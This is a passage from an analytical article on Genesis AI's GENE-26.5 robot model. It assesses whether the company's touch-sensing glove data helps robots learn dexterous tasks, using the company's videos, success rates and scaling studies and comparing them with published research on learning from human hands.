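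The company also hasn't disclosed how often training draws on each source. If gloves supply 10% of the hours and training samples every hour equally, one example in ten comes from a glove. If a third of the examples come from gloves instead, each glove hour counts 4.5 times as much as an hour of video. Other researchers report such choices. *TacOT* (2026) uses balanced batches of human and robot data, while *FACT* (2026) compares fine-tuning mixtures with 10%, 30% and 50% robot data.

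The weights *λₖ* also matter because images contain far more numbers than finger movements. Zhu and colleagues compress each camera image to 3,136 numbers, about 157 times as many as the 20 finger angles in the pipette example. If the loss added up all the errors without weights, the model could reduce it mostly by predicting images better, while barely improving its predictions of finger movements.

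Genesis AI has not disclosed how it encodes a human hand movement as an action, which is the most important omission for the glove. TTP uses a list of 200 places, with 45 for the joint rotations of each human hand and separate ones for the robot's joints, and the network has to learn how they correspond. EgoScale instead converts human finger movements into robot hand movements by retargeting, as *Physical AI* explains. With Genesis Hand 1.0, the company could use the glove's angles directly as robot joint angles. But the robot in the May video very probably had a different hand, so either retargeting software or the model had to make the conversion. If the software did, the May results relied on a step that the company says its new hand will make unnecessary.

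## How well did the trained robot perform, and does that show transfer?

Outsiders can't inspect how GENE-26.5 turns recordings of people into robot skills, so they have to judge it by the robot's performance. Genesis AI has published videos of eight tasks and described several studies of how performance improves with more data, and its chief executive gave some success rates in an interview. This evidence reasonably supports the idea that recordings of people helped the robot. It shows very little about how much the glove contributed, because the company has published no results for a model trained without glove data.

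### The tasks in the videos

The cooking video runs for four minutes and includes more than 20 steps, according to Genesis AI's technical post. The robot cracks an egg with one hand. It turns a tomato with one hand while cutting it with the other, and it handles a towel, a salt mill, a whisk, a spatula and a frying pan. To move the diced tomato, it turns the knife by bracing it against the cutting board, then transfers the pieces with both hands.

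The task in the laboratory video requires more precision, down to the millimetre level according to Genesis AI. The robot picks up a pipette, pushes it into a disposable tip, moves liquid from a beaker to a tube and ejects the tip. It then screws the cap onto the tube, opens a centrifuge by nudging a small button, and sets the tube in the rotor. Finally, it shifts the pipette in its hand to hang it back on the rack.

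A laboratory would also want to know how much liquid ended up in the tube, but the company's description of the task includes no volumes. Weighing the tube would give the volume, since a microlitre of water weighs a milligram. The plunger of a typical pipette has two stops. The user presses to the first stop to draw up the set volume, and to the second only to expel the last drops. Pressing past the first stop when drawing up liquid takes in too much, and the user notices that stop mainly as a rise in resistance. Pipetting is therefore a good test of whether the glove's touch data helps.

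In the other videos, the robot makes a smoothie, unwraps a straw and flips it around in its fingers, and bundles cables with tape. It also picks up four objects with one hand, using a different grasp for each, and sorts them into bins. One model with one set of weights performs all the tasks except piano playing.

An outside program chose the moves for the Rubik's Cube, so the video tests the robot's grip and coordination but not its planning. The robot has to make each turn cleanly without dropping the cube. The program works out its commands during the solve, so it can presumably choose new moves after a bad turn. Genesis AI believes this is the first time a general-purpose two-armed robot has solved the puzzle. It names OpenAI's 2019 system, which used a single hand, as the main precedent.

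The piano video is the weakest evidence for transfer from gloves. A separate model learned to play by reinforcement learning in simulation, guided by human demonstrations, and the company hasn't disclosed whether those demonstrations came from gloves. Outlook Business' *Can Robots Really Cook & Play Piano Like Humans?* quotes Zhou as saying that the team taught a robot a new song within an hour using both human and robot data. That is hard to reconcile with the technical post, unless the "robot data" came from the simulated robot.

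### How much data does a new skill need?

Most of the difficult skills each required less than an hour of robot data. Genesis AI equates this to fewer than 200 episodes for skills shorter than 20 seconds. The two limits roughly agree, since 200 episodes averaging 18 seconds last an hour. The hour probably excludes the time between attempts. If the operator took 10 seconds to put the objects back each time, recording those 200 episodes would take 93 minutes.

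A skill may also need human recordings of the same task. According to Particle.news, each complex skill took hours of human glove data and less than 30 minutes of robot trials. The robot time is within the one-hour limit in the company's technical post, but that limit would leave out the human recordings. If a skill took three hours of human recordings and half an hour of robot trials, for example, the recordings would make up six-sevenths of its data.

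Particle.news is an aggregator, so its summary may not match Zhou's wording. If Zhou spoke only of "human data", the hours could include video recorded without gloves. If the summary is accurate, it is the most direct sign that gloves contributed to the skills in the videos, and it would suggest that people wore them specifically to record those tasks. The company's larger plan is to learn from whatever workers do on the job, and success with purpose-made recordings doesn't show that this will work.

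It is harder to tell how much data the cooking video required. Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control* reports that it took several hundred recorded sequences of movement, but doesn't say whether each sequence covered one step or the whole meal, or whether a person or a robot made the movements. The steps in the video average less than 12 seconds, so 300 recordings of single steps would last under an hour, while 300 recordings of the whole meal would last 20 hours.

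Because the tasks share one model, data for one skill can help with another. A robot that has learned to chop a tomato has already practiced holding a knife, which helps when it has to move the pieces. The hour of data is therefore the extra data used to add one skill to the others, and a robot trained on that skill alone might need more.

A few hundred robot episodes might also be enough to learn some skills without any human data, as 60 per task were in *Hand2Robot*. Those tasks were probably easier than cracking an egg with one hand, so the comparison doesn't show that robot data alone could produce Genesis AI's results. But success with a small amount of robot data doesn't prove transfer. The company would also have to show that the robot does worse when trained on the same robot data alone.

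### Success rates

Zhou gave success rates for the cooking video in an interview with Business Insider. According to a second summary on Particle.news, most cooking steps succeeded about 90 to 95% of the time, but one-handed egg cracking and moving chopped tomato with a knife succeeded only 50 to 60% of the time. Notebookcheck's article gives the same figures in its body but 60 to 70% for difficult tasks in its introduction. The 60 to 70% is probably a mix-up with speed, because the article also reports that the robot moves at 60 to 70% of human speed. These outlets all rely on the same interview, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

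These rates allow a rough estimate of how often the robot would get through the whole meal without a mistake. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance is the product of their success rates. For a run of 18 ordinary steps and the two hard ones, it is

$$P = p_{\text{ordinary}}^{18} \times p_{\text{hard}}^{2}$$

The lower rates give 0.90¹⁸ × 0.50², or about 4%, and the higher rates give about 14%. The table also shows the results if the robot can retry a failed step once.

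| Assumption | With the lower rates | With the higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary steps, no retries | 12% | 36% |
| 18 ordinary and 2 hard steps, no retries | 4% | 14% |
| The same, with one retry for every step except the egg | 31% | 48% |
| The same, with one retry for every step | 47% | 67% |

A retry raises a step's success rate from 90% to 99%, or from 50% to 75%, because the step then fails only if both attempts fail. However, the robot has to notice the mistake and be able to undo it. It can scoop up spilled tomato, but if it crushes an egg, it needs another egg and possibly a clean bowl. It's unclear whether Zhou's rates already count steps that succeeded on a second try. If they do, the rows without retries are the right ones.

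The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If failures tend to happen in the same runs, for instance because the cutting board is badly placed on some days, more of the other runs will be flawless. The chance of a flawless run still can't exceed the success rate of the hardest step, which is 50 to 60%. That chance falls if small mistakes build up. For example, a robot might move tomato successfully in 60% of tests that start with neatly chopped pieces, but do worse after its own untidy chopping.

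The video is consistent with all of these estimates. At a 14% chance per run, the company would need seven attempts on average to film one without a mistake, and at 4% it would need about 27. At four minutes per attempt, that would take between half an hour and two hours of robot time, plus cleanup. The video shows that the robot can complete the meal, but not that it usually does. The company hasn't disclosed how many takes it needed.

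Genesis AI also hasn't disclosed how many trials the rates are based on. If the robot cracked 11 of 20 eggs, the observed rate would be 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74%. With 110 of 200, the interval would narrow to 48% to 62%. It is also unclear what counts as a success, such as whether an egg counts if its contents landed in the bowl with some shell.

In its press release, Genesis AI (2026) claims that GENE-26.5 is the first model to let robots handle objects at a human level. The success rates don't support that description, since the robot drops half the eggs and few professional cooks do. The technical post more cautiously describes the model as a step toward human-level manipulation. Dina reports that by November Zhou was aiming for a robot that "works reliably in the real world, day after day". The robot may have improved a good deal since May, but the May figures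 are for the version in the videos.

### Why a video at normal speed can show a slow robot

Genesis AI labels its videos "1x speed", meaning the footage is not sped up. This matters because a robot that takes 20 minutes to cook a meal can look quick in a video played at five times normal speed. But the label describes only the playback speed, and a robot moving at 60 to 70% of human speed still looks slow at 1x. If that ratio held for the whole meal, a person would finish the four minutes of cooking in about two and a half.

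Slowness alone might not deter a customer, because a robot that works for 12 hours at 65% of human speed does almost as much as a person does in eight. But each failure wastes time and material, so reliability matters more than speed for a job like the one in the cooking video.

The difference in speed also affects how well a human movement transfers. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an egg that hits the rim of a bowl at 65% of the recorded speed has only 42% of the energy. An exact but slower copy of a person's movement could therefore fail to break the shell. The robot would have to strike from further away, squeeze harder, or speed up for that one movement. This may partly explain why egg cracking is among the hardest steps, though the company hasn't published an analysis of the failures. Placing a tube in a rotor doesn't depend on momentum, so a slower copy works as well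 as a fast one.

### Does more data make the robot better?

Genesis AI also compared models trained with different amounts of computing power or data, because a video of one finished model can't show which data made it good. Its technical post describes three kinds of test.

| Test | What the company varied | How it tested the models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Model size and computing power | Predictions on recordings | Error falls as size and computing power grow |
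| Closed-loop, in simulation | Amount of pre-training data | 200 test setups for each point on the chart | More data improves zero-shot performance |
| Fine-tuning, in the real world | Amount of pre-training data | New tasks, many with about 20 to 30 minutes of data each | Faster learning with less data, and better final performance |

The company presents the first two results in charts. The text contains no error values, success rates or model sizes, and it doesn't state how much pre-training data each version received. It shows the direction of each trend, but not whether doubling the data raises the success rate by one percentage point or by 20.

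The open-loop result resembles the scaling laws of language models. Researchers often describe such a trend with a curve like

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L* is the error on recordings that the model hasn't trained on, *C* is the computing power used for training, *L*∞ is the lowest error the model can approach, and *C*₀ and *α* are constants. Genesis AI reports that larger models approach a lower *L*∞. The exponent *α* determines how expensive further progress will be. If it is 0.3, doubling the computing power removes 19% of the error above *L*∞. If it is 0.1, doubling removes only 7%. The text contains no value for *α*.

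A low open-loop error also doesn't guarantee a capable robot. In this kind of test, the model proposes an action for each moment in a recording, but the next moment comes from the recording whatever the model proposed. Suppose the model moves the hand half a millimetre too far left at every step. Each prediction would look almost perfect, but on a robot, without correction, the hand would be 15 millimetres off after 30 steps, or one second, and would miss the egg.

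Genesis AI acknowledges this limitation in the technical post, and its later results confirm it. *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* compared three models on real robots and found that their open-loop scores did not reflect the differences in performance. The company now uses such scores as a check for obvious faults. Those scores measured only how well the models predicted actions, so they may not be the same measure as the error in the scaling chart. Still, the comparison is a good reason to give the first row of the table little weight.

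### The simulated tests

The closed-loop tests are more informative because the model's actions affect the situations it must handle next. The company varied the lighting, backgrounds, objects, layout and instructions. According to Genesis AI, each point on the chart represents 200 setups and over 150 hours of robot work. That is about 45 minutes per setup, so the model must have attempted each one many times. If each attempt took 30 seconds, it would have made about 90 per setup and 18,000 per point. The company estimates that the whole chart would have taken 2,700 hours in the real world, which implies at most 18 points.

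With 18,000 attempts, luck has little effect on the result, but errors in the simulation can still distort it. If simulated tomatoes are less slippery than real ones, the robot's success rate will be too high however many attempts it makes. Genesis AI addressed this by running 14 tasks both in simulation and on real robots, with 200 episodes per task. If all three of its models went through the full set, that would make 8,400 real episodes.

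The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.93), where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A straight-line fit to the simulated results therefore accounts for 81% of the variation in the real ones (the correlation squared), or between 55% and 87% over the interval. The company also measured ranking errors by averaging the largest real differences in performance between models that the simulation reversed. The result was 0.017, which is less than two percentage points if performance means success rate.

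These are good results for a simulator, but the correlation has two limitations. First, it ignores constant errors. If three tasks succeed 30, 50 and 70% of the time in simulation but 10, 30 and 50% of the time in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the simulation overstates every success rate by 20 percentage points. Second, if each point in the company's calculation is one model on one task, part of the correlation could come from some tasks being harder than others. A simulator could score fairly well just by producing lower success rates on harder tasks, without being much help in choosing between two similar models.

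Genesis AI also tests how well a model handles changes, such as a new camera position or a reworded instruction. It makes one change at a time and calculates how much of the original performance remains. A model that falls from 80% success to 60% under new lighting keeps 75% of its performance. A weak model can still score high on this measure, since one that falls from 40% to 38% keeps 95%. Even so, such tests could show whether the robot would work in a different kitchen, which the cooking video can't. The company reports that the tests reveal differences between its models, but the text doesn't include the scores.

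The choice of tasks is a more important limitation for judging the glove. Genesis AI says the tasks in the scaling study cover "common skills". If these are mostly picking up and placing objects, the model may learn them nearly as well from ordinary video as from glove data. The glove should matter most when an object hides the fingers or when the grip must be precise, and better scores on common skills would be weak evidence about those cases. Genesis AI also doesn't specify in the post whether the simulated robot received touch readings. If it didn't, the test couldn't measure what the model had learned from touch.

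### Learning new tasks on a real robot

The fine-tuning study is the company's best evidence for transfer. Genesis AI selected tasks that it had "fully excluded" from pre-training, fine-tuned the model on a small amount of data for each, and tested it on real robots. Models pre-trained on more data learned faster and performed better in the end. Most of the pre-training data is recordings of people, so the result suggests that recordings of people doing other tasks help a robot learn a new one.

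Excluding a task completely is difficult, though. The collection includes internet video, and software would have to search all of it for people cracking eggs. Someone would also have to judge whether opening a pistachio or breaking an egg with two hands counts as the same task. If the exclusion applied only to recordings that carried the task's name, the model may have trained on something very similar. That would make the test easier, but success would still be a form of transfer from people to robots.

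The post's description also covers the complex tasks from the videos. If the company kept those tasks out of pre-training, and if each took hours of glove data, as Particle.news reports, then the company must have used the glove recordings in fine-tuning. The "20 to 30 minutes of data" for the simpler tasks could also be robot data, human data or both. A customer would want to know which, because only robot data requires a working robot on site.

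Other missing figures include the number of new tasks, the trials per task, and the success rates before and after fine-tuning. It would also help to compare the full model with one that had no pre-training but was fine-tuned on the same data. The difference in their performance would measure the value of all the data the company has collected.

### Does any of this isolate the glove?

Genesis AI has a respectable case for its glove even without a direct test. A single model performed seven varied tasks, most of the hardest skills took under an hour of robot data each, and more pre-training improved results both in simulation and on real robots. Several of those tasks depend on grip force and on fingers that the camera can't see. Video records both poorly, so the model must have learned about them from somewhere, and the glove is the richest source in the collection. The robot in the videos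 very probably didn't have the matching hand yet, so a hand that matches the glove more closely might bring further gains. Popa reports that the gloves cost about $300 a pair, so they wouldn't need to contribute much to be worth using.

The phrase "from somewhere" is the weak point, because the robot data for each task also contains information about force. Operators can only complete the task if the robot grips well enough. The model could have learned the right grip from up to 200 robot episodes of a skill, and learned from video how to recognise eggs and sequence the steps. The videos of the robot and its success rates would look the same whether or not it learned the grip this way.

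The scaling studies don't show whether the glove recordings were more useful than ordinary egocentric video, because they varied the total amount of pre-training data. If the company drew smaller samples at random from the same mixture, every increase added glove recordings and video in the same proportion. If it instead added one source after another, the results could reveal something about each, but the post doesn't describe this. In both cases, one would expect more data to improve performance even if the glove recordings were no more useful than the video.

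Genesis AI has not published a comparison of GENE-26.5 trained with and without the glove data, with everything else unchanged. It could run one fairly easily, because people who wear the gloves also wear a head camera, so the company could delete the glove measurements and keep the video from the same recordings.

| Version of the model | What a drop in performance would measure |
|---|---|
| All data | The baseline for the others |
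| All data, but without the glove's touch readings | The value of touch |
| Glove recordings reduced to their head-camera video | The value of touch and finger tracking together |
| Glove recordings replaced by the same number of hours of other egocentric video | The value of the glove recordings as a whole, including the choice of people and tasks |

The third version is the most important. The software would estimate hand positions from the images, as it does for other egocentric video. If the robot then cracked eggs just as well, the sensors would have added nothing for that task, however useful the videos were. The fourth version alone could mislead. If the glove wearers were skilled cooks and the other video showed people tidying up, the benefit of training on skilled cooking would be mistaken for a benefit of the glove.

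The company would also have to remove the same signals from fine-tuning, or the model would still get glove data from the hours of human recordings for each skill. All versions should have the same robot data and the same amount of training. Repeating the test with, say, 10, 30 and 60 minutes of robot data per skill would be useful, because the glove probably helps most when robot data is scarce. If its advantage disappeared at 60 minutes, gloves would still save money but wouldn't make the robot more capable.

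The tasks should include some where the glove is expected to matter, such as cracking an egg or pipetting an exact volume, and some where it isn't, such as moving boxes. An advantage only in the first group would fit the company's explanation. If the advantage were equal in both groups, that would suggest another cause, such as cleaner glove recordings.

Testers would need about 160 attempts with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 55% to 70%. Testing four versions on egg cracking would therefore use about 640 eggs. This is a modest amount of testing for the company, which has already run 200 episodes per task on 14 tasks to check its simulator. Training would be a larger expense than the eggs. Retraining the largest model three times could be very expensive, and each version should ideally be trained more than once because results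 vary by chance between training runs. Genesis AI also has a smaller model, called Small, which would be enough for a first answer. The company's simulator can complete in under half an hour an evaluation that would take over 200 hours on a real robot, so the company could screen all four versions there and use real eggs only for the final test.

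## What have other experiments found about learning from human hands?

Genesis AI has not published a test of its glove, but other groups have run experiments relevant to three assumptions behind its data engine: that robots improve as they train on more recordings of people, that touch readings provide useful information that video can't, and that a robot hand works best if it matches a human one. Published results strongly support using more human data and show that touch helps with some tasks, but the value of a matching hand is largely untested.

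### More hours of human video

The most relevant experiment on data quantity is NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a robot model on 20,854 hours of first-person video. That is about a tenth of the total human data Genesis AI reports. The recordings cover 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks in places such as homes, flower shops and repair workshops. For most recordings, software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand from the images. Retargeting then turned those points into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The team also used 829 hours from a headset that tracks hands more accurately.

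To measure the effect of quantity, the researchers trained separate models on about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They tested each model on 2,000 new recordings of people and calculated the mean squared error of its predicted wrist and finger movements. The lowest error that each model reached fits the formula

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

where *L* is the error and *D* the amount of data. The paper defines *D* as a number of hours, but this must be a slip, because *L* would then be negative above about 3,000 hours and a squared error can't be negative. The formula makes sense if *D* counts thousands of hours. In that case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data removes about 0.002. The fit is almost perfect (*R*² = 0.9983), though it rests on only five points.

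More video also improved the real robot's performance. After fine-tuning on robot data, the average task score rose from 0.30 for the model trained on 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 for the one trained on 20,000. The score gives partial credit. In a syringe task, for example, a robot that picks up the syringe, aims it at a tube and draws up the liquid gets 0.4, even if it then drops everything.

That increase is about 0.095 per doubling. At that rate, the score would reach its maximum of 1 at around 166,000 hours, so the gains would have to shrink before a collection reached the size of Genesis AI's. Zheng and colleagues saw no levelling off up to 20,000 hours, but their results can't show how much the next 180,000 would add.

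They also found that a model's error on recordings closely tracked its performance on the robot. Genesis AI found no such match when it compared three of its own models. Both findings can be true, because it is much easier to rank models when one has trained on 20 times as much data as another than when they are nearly equally good.

### Is the 54% relative or in percentage points?

The best-known result in the paper is a 54% improvement in average success over a model with no pre-training. The robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro humanoid with two 22-degree-of-freedom hands. It had to roll up a shirt, take a single card from a deck and sort it, move fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps, and transfer liquid with a syringe. Fine-tuning used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except the shirt, which used 20. The researchers trained each version of the model twice and usually tested each copy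 ten times per task. For the bottle caps, the paper gives both 12 and 16 as the number of trials per copy, so each version had between 104 and 112 trials in total.

The version that achieved the 54% had also gone through "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. For this stage, the team recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot doing 344 similar tabletop tasks, with matching cameras and scenes. The people wore gloves that tracked their fingers but did not record touch. The glove recordings made up only about 0.2% of the hours of human data in the experiment.

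The 54% improvement is in percentage points, although neither the paper's abstract nor NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), a web page that summarises the project, specifies this. Labellerr's *How NVIDIA EgoScale Trains Robots Using Human Hand Movements* gives average success rates of 56% with both stages and 2% with no pre-training. A relative improvement of 54% would only have raised 2% to about 3%. Labellerr sells annotation for this kind of video, so it has an interest in the result, but the difference between its figures matches the paper's number exactly.

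With more than 100 trials per version, the gap is too large to be due to chance. However, the baseline almost never succeeded, and the best version still failed 44% of the time. The gain also came from pre-training and mid-training together. When each was used alone, pre-training on human video beat mid-training on most tasks, and the combination did best.

These results support Genesis AI's decision to collect large amounts of human data, but they weaken the argument that its robot's skills must have come from the glove. NVIDIA's robot learned to handle a syringe without any touch data, and nearly all its human finger positions came from video. Apart from four hours of robot data shared by all tasks, it also needed no more robot data per task than Genesis AI's fine-tuning limit of 200 episodes.

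Another of the team's tests does support recording finger movements in detail. When the researchers pre-trained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot did badly on every task, often holding tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. Pre-training on fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors in those positions could produce implausible joint angles and unstable grasps. Pre-training on full joint angles gave the most consistent results. The experiment didn't test whether measuring those angles with a glove would help further.

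### Conditions for human data to help

Mid-training also let the NVIDIA robot learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles, for which it had that many demonstrations for each of three bottles. Versions that skipped either pre-training or mid-training failed. The main text calls these scores success rates, but the appendix describes a scale with partial credit, so the share of attempts the robot fully completed may be lower than the scores. The shirt task was also not entirely new, since the mid-training data included folding a towel.

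*EgoVerse* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment run in several laboratories on different robots. Training on human and robot data together consistently improved performance, but adding more human data reliably helped only when the training set included human and robot recordings of the same tasks in similar scenes.

This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's results, since the five models in its data-size comparison improved without any mid-training. Fine-tuning on up to 100 robot demonstrations per task may have provided the missing connection between human and robot data. NVIDIA's method also differs in that it trains on human data first instead of mixing it with robot data throughout. In either case, without robot data from similar work, Genesis AI can't count on each new hour from a garage or a laboratory to improve its robot.

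The best counterexample is *HumanEgo* (2026), in which a robot did best with no robot data at all. The researchers kept the total at 30 minutes of recordings and varied the proportions:

| Human video | Teleoperation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 65% |
| 7.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 72.5% |
| 22.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 90% |
| 30 minutes | None | 95% |

In *Hand2Robot* and *DexRoam*, by contrast, human demonstrations rarely or never worked on their own. The type of robot may explain some of the difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TouchBridge* that the *HumanEgo* method has only worked on grippers with two parallel jaws, which have far fewer movements to learn than a hand. The comparison also holds recording time constant, not the number of demonstrations, which favours human video if people work faster than teleoperators. The success rates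 are consistent with 40 trials per mixture, in which case the last step from 90% to 95% is only two extra successes, too few to show that a little robot data does harm.

The benefit of human data can also depend on where the robot is tested. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tested a robot in scenes it had never encountered. On a task of putting objects in a container, adding human data raised the share of completed steps from 20% to 40%. One would expect this kind of benefit from varied recordings, which show the robot more places than its operators could take it to. A company could miss this benefit if it tested its robot only in the room where the robot had trained.

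### Does touch add anything to vision?

All the experiments described so far rely on cameras and recorded movements. To find out what touch adds, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without touch data. Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *OSMO* with their 12-sensor glove.

One person recorded 140 demonstrations of wiping marks off a whiteboard with a sponge, about two hours of data. Software estimated the hand's position from camera images and converted it into commands for a robot arm and a six-degree-of-freedom hand. The robot was trained without any robot data, and it wore the same kind of glove as the person so that its touch readings and camera images resembled those in the recordings.

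Each version of the model made 12 attempts, and the researchers measured the percentage of marker ink that it removed:

| Information available to the robot | Average share of marks erased | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 27% | ±32 points |
| Joint positions and camera | 56% | ±30 points |
| Joint positions, camera and touch | 72% | ±27 points |

Touch added 16 percentage points, but the results vary so much that this could be luck. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +40 points. The types of failure are better evidence that touch helped. Without it, the robot often pressed too lightly or lost its grip on the sponge, and those failures disappeared when touch was added. The robot still tended to miss part of the marks, which Yin and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in hand tracking,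 retargeting and camera calibration. A glove that also tracked the fingers accurately might reduce some of those errors.

*DexUMI* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested touch on a wider range of tasks. People wore an exoskeleton with touch sensors like those on the robot's hand, and the robot made 20 attempts at each task. The table shows the results for the best way tested of representing finger movements.

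| Task | Success with touch | Success without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a small cube in a cup | 100% | 95% |
| Opening an egg carton | 85% | 90% |
| Moving tea leaves with tweezers, first hand | 85% | 90% |
| Moving tea leaves with tweezers, second hand | 85% | 80% |
| Picking up salt, after two other steps | 75% | 15% |

Each five-point difference is one attempt, so touch had no clear effect in the first four rows. In the salt task, it raised successes from 3 to 15 out of 20. The bowl blocked most of the camera's view, and the sensors gave a strong signal when the fingers reached the salt. Robots with touch always pushed their fingers into the salt before closing them, while robots without it sometimes closed them in the air.

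Adding touch data can also make a robot perform worse. When the model predicted exact finger positions instead of changes in position, adding touch cut its success rate with the cube from 90% to 10%. Xu and colleagues blame noisy sensors. On one of the two robot hands, the sensors drifted after strong pressure, and the matching ones on the exoskeleton drifted often because people press harder than the robot does. Workers wearing Genesis AI's glove will press hard too, especially mechanics. Unless the company detects and corrects drift, its touch data could make the model perform worse.

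The results fit the expectation that touch matters more for cracking an egg or pipetting than for moving boxes.

### Touch as a guide to the right movement

A touch-sensing glove can benefit even a robot without touch sensors, because the glove's touch readings can improve the recorded movements before the robot trains on them. Ordinary retargeting doesn't account for contact unless the software has a model of the object. Zhang and colleagues show that touch readings can replace that model.

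Their wearers put small grids of touch sensors on the fingertips of finger-tracking gloves. The robot has grids in the same places. If sensor *m* is at position *rₘ* on the fingertip and measures a response *sₘ*, the centre of the contact is approximately

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_m s_m r_m}{\sum_m s_m}$$

For example, if three sensors in a row are 2 millimetres apart and read 1, 3 and 0, the centre is 1.5 millimetres from the first one. The software then looks for robot joint angles that put this point of the robot's fingertip where the person's was. It also tries to preserve the arrangement of all the fingertips touching something, on both hands.

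The researchers tested this on robot hands with 20 degrees of freedom, using four tasks: screwing in a bulb, applying sauce, grasping a fragile object and turning a page. They converted the human recordings into robot data and fine-tuned an existing model on that data, without any robot demonstrations of the tasks.

| Source of the fine-tuning data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Human recordings, retargeted with touch | 72.5% |
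| Human recordings, retargeted with DexPilot | 47.5% |
| Human recordings, retargeted with UniDex | 30% |
| The same number of teleoperated demonstrations | 77.5% |

The retargeting methods DexPilot and UniDex don't use touch, but they also differ from the new method in other ways, so touch may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result is some of the best published support for a touch-sensing glove, because the gain came from how the software used the recordings, not from having more of them.

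Genesis AI claims that its glove is up to five times as efficient as teleoperation. In the comparison with teleoperation described above, people recorded demonstrations seven times as fast with the glove, and the robot trained on them was only five percentage points less successful. Xu and colleagues counted the successful demonstrations that the same person recorded in 15-minute sessions, and found 3.2 times as many with the exoskeleton as with teleoperation. Genesis AI's figure falls between these two, so it is plausible for some tasks. The exoskeleton was still slower than a bare hand, which is a reason to prefer a thin glove if its data is good enough.

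*Ego2Real* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses touch data from a glove in two stages. The researchers first reconstruct the person's hands and the object from a depth camera's images. Wherever the glove registers contact, the software moves that part of the reconstructed hand onto the object's surface. The robot then practises in simulation, earning rewards for touching the object with the same regions of the hand, at the same times and with similar force. The researchers report higher success rates when both stages use touch. The trained robot works without touch sensors, using the positions of the object and its own joints.

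Converting touch to ordinary units of force is another way to avoid needing the same sensors on the person and the robot. *GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) measures the force of a person's fingertips in newtons and estimates the robot's force in the same unit, although the robot hand has no touch sensors. A model that used only camera images failed in all 15 attempts to grasp the object. Models that were also given the hand's commanded position could grasp it, so the failures don't show that touch was essential. The force readings had the narrower benefit of determining how hard the robot gripped, which is important for holding fragile objects such as eggs.

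These experiments mostly involve a few tasks and small datasets collected in the same setting as the test. None shows how much touch adds at Genesis AI's scale, to a model that has already trained on 200,000 hours of human recordings. With that much video, a model might learn to infer some forces from visible cues, such as how far a sponge bends.

### Must the robot hand match the human hand?

The experiments on matching are the least favorable to the company, because several very different robot hands have learned from people. Zheng and colleagues transferred their model from the 22-degree-of-freedom hand to a Unitree G1 humanoid, whose three-fingered hands have only seven degrees of freedom. Small adapter networks translated between the model's shared representation of movement and each robot's joints. The mid-training data also included recordings from the G1.

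The G1 had two tasks, which were to put a pen in a bin and to pass plates from one hand to the other before placing them in a rack. The researchers trained each version twice and tested each copy ten times per task. Human pre-training raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks compared with training on the same G1 data alone.

Like the May videos, this result counts against the claim that human recordings translate badly to any hand that isn't an exact match. NVIDIA's main experiment does too, because its 20,854 hours came from people with different hand sizes, and the software retargeted all of them to one robot hand. The seven-degree-of-freedom hand benefited from human data, but picking up pens and plates is easier than using a syringe, so the experiment doesn't show that it can learn everything a human-like hand can.

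Xu and colleagues adapted the human side to match the robot hand as closely as possible. They designed a separate exoskeleton for each of two robot hands, one with six motors and one with 12. A computer search adjusted each exoskeleton's lengths and joint positions until its fingertips could reach the same positions as the robot's, while leaving room for the wearer's thumb. Sensors in the exoskeleton's joints recorded their angles directly, so the software didn't need to estimate them from fingertip positions.

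The robots trained on no teleoperated demonstrations and succeeded in 86% of attempts, averaged over five combinations of task and hand with 20 attempts each. This is the strongest published result here for matching the two sides, but the researchers didn't train the same robots on recordings from an ordinary glove, so it doesn't test whether matching the joints helped.

They did test the effect of appearance. Their software replaced the exoskeleton in the video with an image of the robot hand. Without this step, success fell from 95% to 20% for the cube and from 90% to 5% for the egg carton, even though the recorded joint angles were the same. A robot with matching joints can still fail if its camera images look different from those it trained on. If Genesis AI's robot hand and the worker's glove have the same covering, the visual resemblance could help as much as the matching joints. Yin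 and colleagues used this kind of resemblance when they put the same glove on a person and a robot.

The table shows which parts of the human and robot setups each group matched.

| Study | Motors or degrees of freedom in the robot hand | What the human and robot setups shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 22 | Cameras and scenes, in mid-training only | 56% success |
| Zheng and colleagues, on the G1 | 7 | No close match between the hands | Over 30 points better than without human pre-training |
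| Xu and colleagues | 6 and 12 | Fingertip movement, touch sensors and camera view | 86% success |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | Fingertip touch sensors and wrist cameras | 72.5% success |
| Yin and colleagues | 6 | The glove, and roughly the size of the hand | 72% of marks erased |

The tasks differ, so the results can't be used to rank the approaches, but they show that matching the joints is only one way to make human data useful. Zhang and colleagues used a glove that needs no mechanical match to the robot's joints and came close to the success rate of teleoperated data. *TacOT* also matches the sensing rather than the joints, with force sensors on the fingertips of both the glove and the robot hand. These methods still depend on retargeting or a learned alignment between human and robot data, which Genesis AI wants to make unnecessary.

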